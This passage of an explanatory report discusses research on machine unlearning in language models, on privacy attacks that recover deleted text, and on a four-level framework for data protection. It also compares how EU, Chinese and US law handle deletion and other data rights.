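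Du and colleagues applied this to two models with about 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to guess people's age or income from synthetic comments. In one case, gradient ascent appeared to reduce the share of detectable texts from 21% to 1.6% under an older audit, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 17.2% remained detectable under the new one. In the worst cases, more than 70% of the texts remained detectable, whereas full retraining did remove them. Mislabelled texts are a deliberate worst case, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for ordinary texts, but they show that a method can pass the usual audit and still fail for the most exposed records.

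### How deletion can expose the deleted text

Deletion also creates a new risk. Even if the deletion is perfect, an attacker with access to the model before and after it may learn whose data the operator deleted. If the model's error on a text rises sharply between the two versions, the operator probably deleted that text. In a test with 64 texts, an attacker who saw only the models' scores correctly identified about 27 deleted texts on average, while making one mistake, when the model was fully retrained. The best result against any approximate deletion method was about 22.

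An organisation with both full sets of parameters can also reconstruct the text. The difference between the two versions acts much like a gradient, so the attacker can search for a text that would have caused it, as in gradient inversion. Du and colleagues recovered 66% to 82% of the words on one model and 15% to 47% on the other, depending on the unlearning method and dataset. The test conditions favoured the attacker, since the model had trained on 1,000 texts and the operator deleted only one.

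An operator can make such comparisons harder by withdrawing old versions and deleting many records at once. ERASER already batches deletions for a different purpose, but this might help here too.

### Checking a deletion without a retrained model

The most direct way to check unlearning is to compare the result with a model retrained without the data, but an operator who had that model could use it instead. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Ren co-authored, examines the alternatives and finds them unreliable. Some tests measure how much a reply overlaps with the original answer. If that answer was "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", the same sentence with a wrong name can score higher than the correct reply "J.K. Rowling is their author". Multiple-choice tests are unreliable because a model can often work out the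 right option without having trained on the text.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 unlearning methods, also finds that models with the same multiple-choice result can behave very differently. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) says such task scores may be deceptive and investigates whether further training can reverse unlearning. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that some tests put new information into the model, so a correct answer may come from the test itself.

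Miao and colleagues' own test, DCUE, uses only the words that matter in each answer, such as the author's name. It compares the probabilities that the unlearned model gives these words with those from the original public model, which never trained on the private data, and takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Part of this gap comes from private data that the operator was allowed to keep, so DCUE also measures the gap on unused validation questions and subtracts it. If the gap is 0.40 on the deleted data and 0.12 on the validation questions, the corrected gap is 0.28. A statistical test turns the corrected gap into a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means no detectable trace of the deleted data.

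Six unlearning methods were tested on two models, and all scored close to zero. In the test of removing 2% of the data from LLaMA2-7B, the best method scored 0.00000004, compared with 0.00000002 for the model without any unlearning and 0.90 for the retrained model.

These scores exaggerate the difference because they measure how strong the evidence is that something remains, not how much remains. For n answers and a corrected gap of D, the score is roughly 2·exp(−2nD²). With 400 answers, a gap of 0.28 gives about 10⁻²⁷, and halving the gap raises the score only to about 0.0000003. A method could therefore remove a lot and still score near zero. Here, though, the scores were so close to those of the untouched models that the methods probably removed very little.

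DCUE also needs the model's probabilities, the original public model and some unused data of the same kind. An operator can supply all of these, but a patient who can only chat with the model can't run the test without the operator's help.

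## How do Ren and his co-authors think data in AI should be protected and regulated?

Ren and his co-authors want people and companies to keep control of their data at every stage of a model's life, from the training set to the model's output. They argue for this in a 2025 paper that sorts protections into four levels and checks which of them existing laws cover.

Ren seems to have said little in public about data policy in his own name. In *Data Security*, the abstract for a talk at the 2024 communications conference IEEE/CIC ICCC, he calls the ability to develop and use data an essential indicator of how competitive companies and countries are. He says the research is motivated by the high risk to data from leaks, damage and privacy breaches. His argument is therefore mostly about protecting a valuable asset. He does not call data security a precondition for trustworthy AI, although he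 and his co-authors come close to saying so in the joint paper.

### What counts as data

*Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) contains an argument and a review of methods, but no original experiments. Four of the eleven authors, including Ren, list only Zhejiang University's State Key Laboratory as their affiliation. The others include researchers at IBM, Oxford and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

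They argue that data protection used to mean protecting the content of a file, for example by encrypting a photograph. Much of the value of data now lies in what a model can do with it, so they want to protect five kinds of data:

- **Training datasets**, which may contain personal or copyrighted material and cost a lot to collect and label.
- **Trained models**, which hold a compressed form of the training data and are often trade secrets.
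- **Deployment data**, such as the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot (the system prompt) and the documents it looks up to answer questions.
- **User input**, such as the secret source code that Samsung employees pasted into ChatGPT in 2023.
- **AI-generated content**, which developers also use to train further models.

Each of these can leak separately. A hospital could keep its patient records safe and still lose the model it trained on them.

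This idea is much broader than data protection in European law, which covers personal data. It puts a patient's record and a company's system prompt in the same category, and their owners' interests can conflict. For example, an artist may want to know what a company trained its model on, while the company wants to keep that secret. Li and colleagues say their four levels make such trade-offs explicit, but they give no rule for deciding whose control should take priority.

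### The four levels, applied to an illustrator

Suppose an illustrator has 50 drawings on her website, and a company wants to train an image generator on them.

The strictest level, **non-usability**, means nobody can use the data for training or inference without permission. The illustrator could encrypt her drawings, but then the public couldn't see them either. She could instead turn them into "unlearnable examples" by changing the pixels in ways people don't notice. A model can then reduce its training error by picking up on these changes, so it learns little about the drawings themselves. Li and colleagues write that data at this level remain protected "even in worst-case scenarios". That may be true of well-encrypted files, but it is doubtful for altered images. *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), an earlier survey of ways to protect data from generative AI, notes that researchers had already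 proposed attacks that defeat these protections. The illustrator also can't update copies that other people have downloaded, so a new attack would work on all of them.

**Privacy preservation** lets the company use the drawings while hiding sensitive information. Some methods alter the data, for instance by removing her home address from the files or adding noise. Others, such as homomorphic encryption and federated learning, leave the data unchanged but prevent direct access.

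This level does not help her much, because she wants to protect her style, which everyone can see. Even differential privacy may not protect it. Suppose the company trains with ε at 0.1 and counts each drawing as one record. That strictly limits the effect of any one drawing, but all 50 together can make an outcome up to e^(50 × 0.1) = e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, which is practically no guarantee.

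With **traceability**, the company can use the drawings almost freely, but she can find out that it used them. She could hide a watermark in them before publishing, or use membership inference to test whether the finished model was trained on them. Li and colleagues also list cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single bit of a file. A hash can show that someone has changed a drawing, but it can't identify a resized copy.

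The most permissive level is **deletability**. The company can train on everything, but must remove the drawings' influence from the model if she later withdraws consent. Retraining the model does this but is very expensive, and current unlearning methods for language models leave detectable traces.

She would also have to specify what she wants removed. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between removing a single item, a person's identity, a style, and a link between two facts. A model could still imitate her style after one of her drawings is removed, and it could still contain her name and address after the link between them is removed.

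### Do the levels form one scale?

Li and colleagues arrange the levels on a single scale, from strong protection with little use of the data to weak protection with full use. The order makes sense as a ranking of how much each level restricts the company before training, but less sense as a ranking of how much protection the illustrator ends up with. Deletability can protect her more than traceability, although it ranks lower, because retraining without her drawings removes their influence, whereas a watermark only helps her prove that the company used them. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that deletability gives the lowest "immediate" protection.

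The levels can also be combined. The illustrator could watermark her drawings, remove her address from the files and still demand deletion later. But some combinations conflict. Li and colleagues count China's requirement to log users' prompts as traceability, yet the log is also a new collection of private data that could leak. If users encrypt their prompts, the company can't keep a readable log. Blockchain records, which Li and colleagues also list under traceability, are almost impossible to alter, so a personal detail stored in one would be very hard to delete.

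The levels are probably more useful as four separate questions about a system: who can use the data, what stays hidden, what an outsider can trace, and what the operator can remove.

### Membership inference as an auditing tool

The test that could help the illustrator catch the company could also reveal a patient's diagnosis to a neighbour, so defences against that kind of attack also make the test less useful for audits.

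The definition of differential privacy shows by how much. Let S be the set of models that her test would flag as trained on a particular drawing. The probability of landing in S is the true positive rate (TPR) if the company used the drawing and the false positive rate (FPR) if it did not, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε at 0.1, δ at zero and a false positive rate of 1%, she would have at most a 1.1% chance of detecting a drawing that the company had used. A company that trained on scraped art this way would also be hiding evidence of that use. She might do better by testing all 50 drawings together, since the limit would then be 148 times 1%, which is above 100% and so doesn't restrict her detection rate. The test could still fail, but Hu and colleagues' attacks on image models worked much better on sets than on single examples.

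An accusation also needs better evidence than an attack does. If 1,000 illustrators tested a model that had used none of their work, a test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag the model for about 10 of them. To measure that rate, each illustrator would need similar drawings that the company certainly never had. Unpublished drawings from the same years might work, but newer ones would bring back the date problem.

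A random watermark gives clearer evidence. Suppose she picks one of 1,000 possible marks at random before publishing, and the finished model responds more strongly to her mark than to any of the other 999. If the company had not used her drawings, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000. However, this doesn't help with drawings already online without a mark.

Regulators face the same conflict. Requiring companies to give everyone detailed access to their models would help artists audit the models, but it would also help attackers. Giving access only to independent auditors would reduce this risk.

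### How the laws compare

Li and colleagues list 18 laws, guidelines and plans and mark which of the four levels each one covers. They describe the three main systems as follows:

| | General approach | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Detailed rights that people can enforce | A right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| China | State supervision, with consent, labelling and logging requirements | Nominally protected, with limited enforcement |
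| United States | No comprehensive federal law; state and sector laws | Available under some laws, such as California's privacy act |

The list is a rough guide at best. It mixes binding laws with voluntary guidelines and proposals, including a Canadian AI bill that lapsed in January 2025. Some of the marks also contradict the text. Li and colleagues mark California's act as covering all four levels, but they write that it covers only privacy preservation and deletability. In the July 2025 version, they mark deletability as the only level that China's Personal Information Protection Law doesn't cover, although they write that Chinese law nominally protects it.

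The text is more accurate about China. Article 47 of the law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations to delete personal information in several cases, including when someone withdraws consent. If an organisation fails to do so, the person can demand deletion. Li and colleagues give the GDPR full marks, although its article on erasure doesn't mention a model's parameters. It would therefore be inconsistent to mark China down on the grounds that Article 47 covers stored information and doesn't mention parameters either.

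Article 47 also has an exception that matters for AI. If deletion is technically difficult, the organisation can keep the information but must stop all processing other than storing it and keeping it secure. The article does not specify whether running a model trained on the information counts as processing. If it does, the organisation might have to switch the model off; otherwise, it could keep using the model much as before.

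Enforcement in China has become stricter. In 2025, regulators began cracking down on violations of the right to request deletion, according to China Law Library's *Compliant Personal Information Retention and Deletion*, and new rules require auditors to inspect companies' deletion policies closely. China's interim rules for generative AI also require providers to respond to deletion requests, according to Caixin Global's 2026 summary of an opinion piece. The same piece describes new draft rules for organisations that handle personal information on a large scale. Even with stricter enforcement, companies may still be unable to remove a record's influence from a model.

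Other parts of the comparison are also out of date. Li and colleagues list China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which the country's legislature systematically amended for the first time in 2025, according to Conventus Law's *China Data Protection And Cybersecurity*.

Ren and his co-authors probably overstate how well EU law protects data. They write that the GDPR enforces all four levels "robustly", but later in the same section say that laws rarely specify how a company should delete data from a model. Ruschemeier (2025) sees critical and often overlooked friction between generative AI and data protection law in *Generative AI and data protection*.

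### The gaps they want regulators to close

Li and colleagues worry about enforcement across borders. In their example, a company collects data in the United States, stores them in Singapore and uses them to train a model for Europe, so only some protections may apply. They suggest common minimum standards, or systems that adjust their protections to local law. This could work for watermarks, which a company can add to some outputs and not others. Deletion would be harder to adjust because users in different countries often share one model, so the company would have to delete the data for everyone or run separate models.

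They also want technical requirements for deletion. Mo (2024) explains in *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models* that legal scholars developed their ideas about erasure mainly around search engines. A search engine can remove a link, but a language model has no separate entry for each person. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) adds that if a model invents a false detail about someone, there is no record to correct or erase. A useful standard would have to state which test a model must pass after deletion, and the existing tests are unreliable. Until they improve, regulators could require full retraining or accept unlearning that may not have worked.

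The remaining gap is data that are not personal, such as artworks, company documents and the models themselves. Privacy laws do not cover these, and copyright and trade secret laws protect them unevenly. The illustrator therefore has clearer rights over her home address than over her style. Wei and Pan reach a similar conclusion about China in *A Study of Rights Protection Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data*. The country's 2022 framework treats data largely as property, which they argue does not fit the way developers build language models.

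AI-generated content makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues worry that a company could "launder" copyrighted drawings by training one model on them and a second on the first model's output. Ownership of the output is often unclear. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Information Technology 2026*, Chinese courts are becoming more cautious about granting it copyright and look for human creative contribution. Li and colleagues suggest watermarking output so that it can be traced to a model, whether or not anyone holds copyright in it.

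Many of these protections depend on people acting for themselves. The illustrator has to alter her drawings, test the model and ask for deletion, while the company knows far more about what it did. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* argues that data protection should rely less on individual control and more on holding institutions accountable. Li and colleagues' proposal that regulators make companies disclose their datasets fits this view. Disclosure would probably help the illustrator more than any tool she could use alone, since she could check a list for her drawings instead of inferring from the model's behaviour whether they were used.

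### Data protection and data safety

Li and colleagues distinguish data protection, which is control over how people use data and models, from data safety, which concerns harm from the content of data or from a model's behaviour. Copying a hospital's model without permission is a protection failure even if the copy harms nobody. If the hospital's own model misdiagnoses women because its training data came mostly from men, that is a safety failure, even if every patient consented.

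Protection and regulation overlap in practice. An attacker who plants bad examples in the training data can make a model reveal private records, and someone who steals an image generator can use it to produce deepfakes. Watermarks can help both an artist trace her work and a platform filter out misinformation.

Li and colleagues focus on protection because they consider control over data "often a prerequisite" for solving complex safety problems. This is plausible when the data causes the problem, since a developer who knows where each record came from can find and remove the bad ones. It is less convincing for other failures, because a model could still be biased, unreliable or easy to manipulate even if its developer had permission for every record, could trace them all and could delete any on request. The four levels do not cover fairness, robustness or content moderation, which Li and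 colleagues call equally critical, so a system could meet all four without being trustworthy.

### Reception

The paper has had little visible influence so far. There is no clear sign that a regulator has adopted the four levels or that other researchers have disputed them in detail.

Others had already covered much of the subject when Li and colleagues wrote what they call the first timely overview of data protection in the generative AI era. *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2023) had proposed a framework for the whole life cycle of data, and *U Can't Gen This?* had distinguished methods that limit the use of data from methods that trace it. Li and colleagues mainly add a single list that combines these protections with privacy and deletion, and they compare laws against it. Newer work does not always start from that list. For example, *The Right Tool for the Job*, a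 paper on choosing defences against privacy threats, uses a separate framework called LINDDUN4GenAI.
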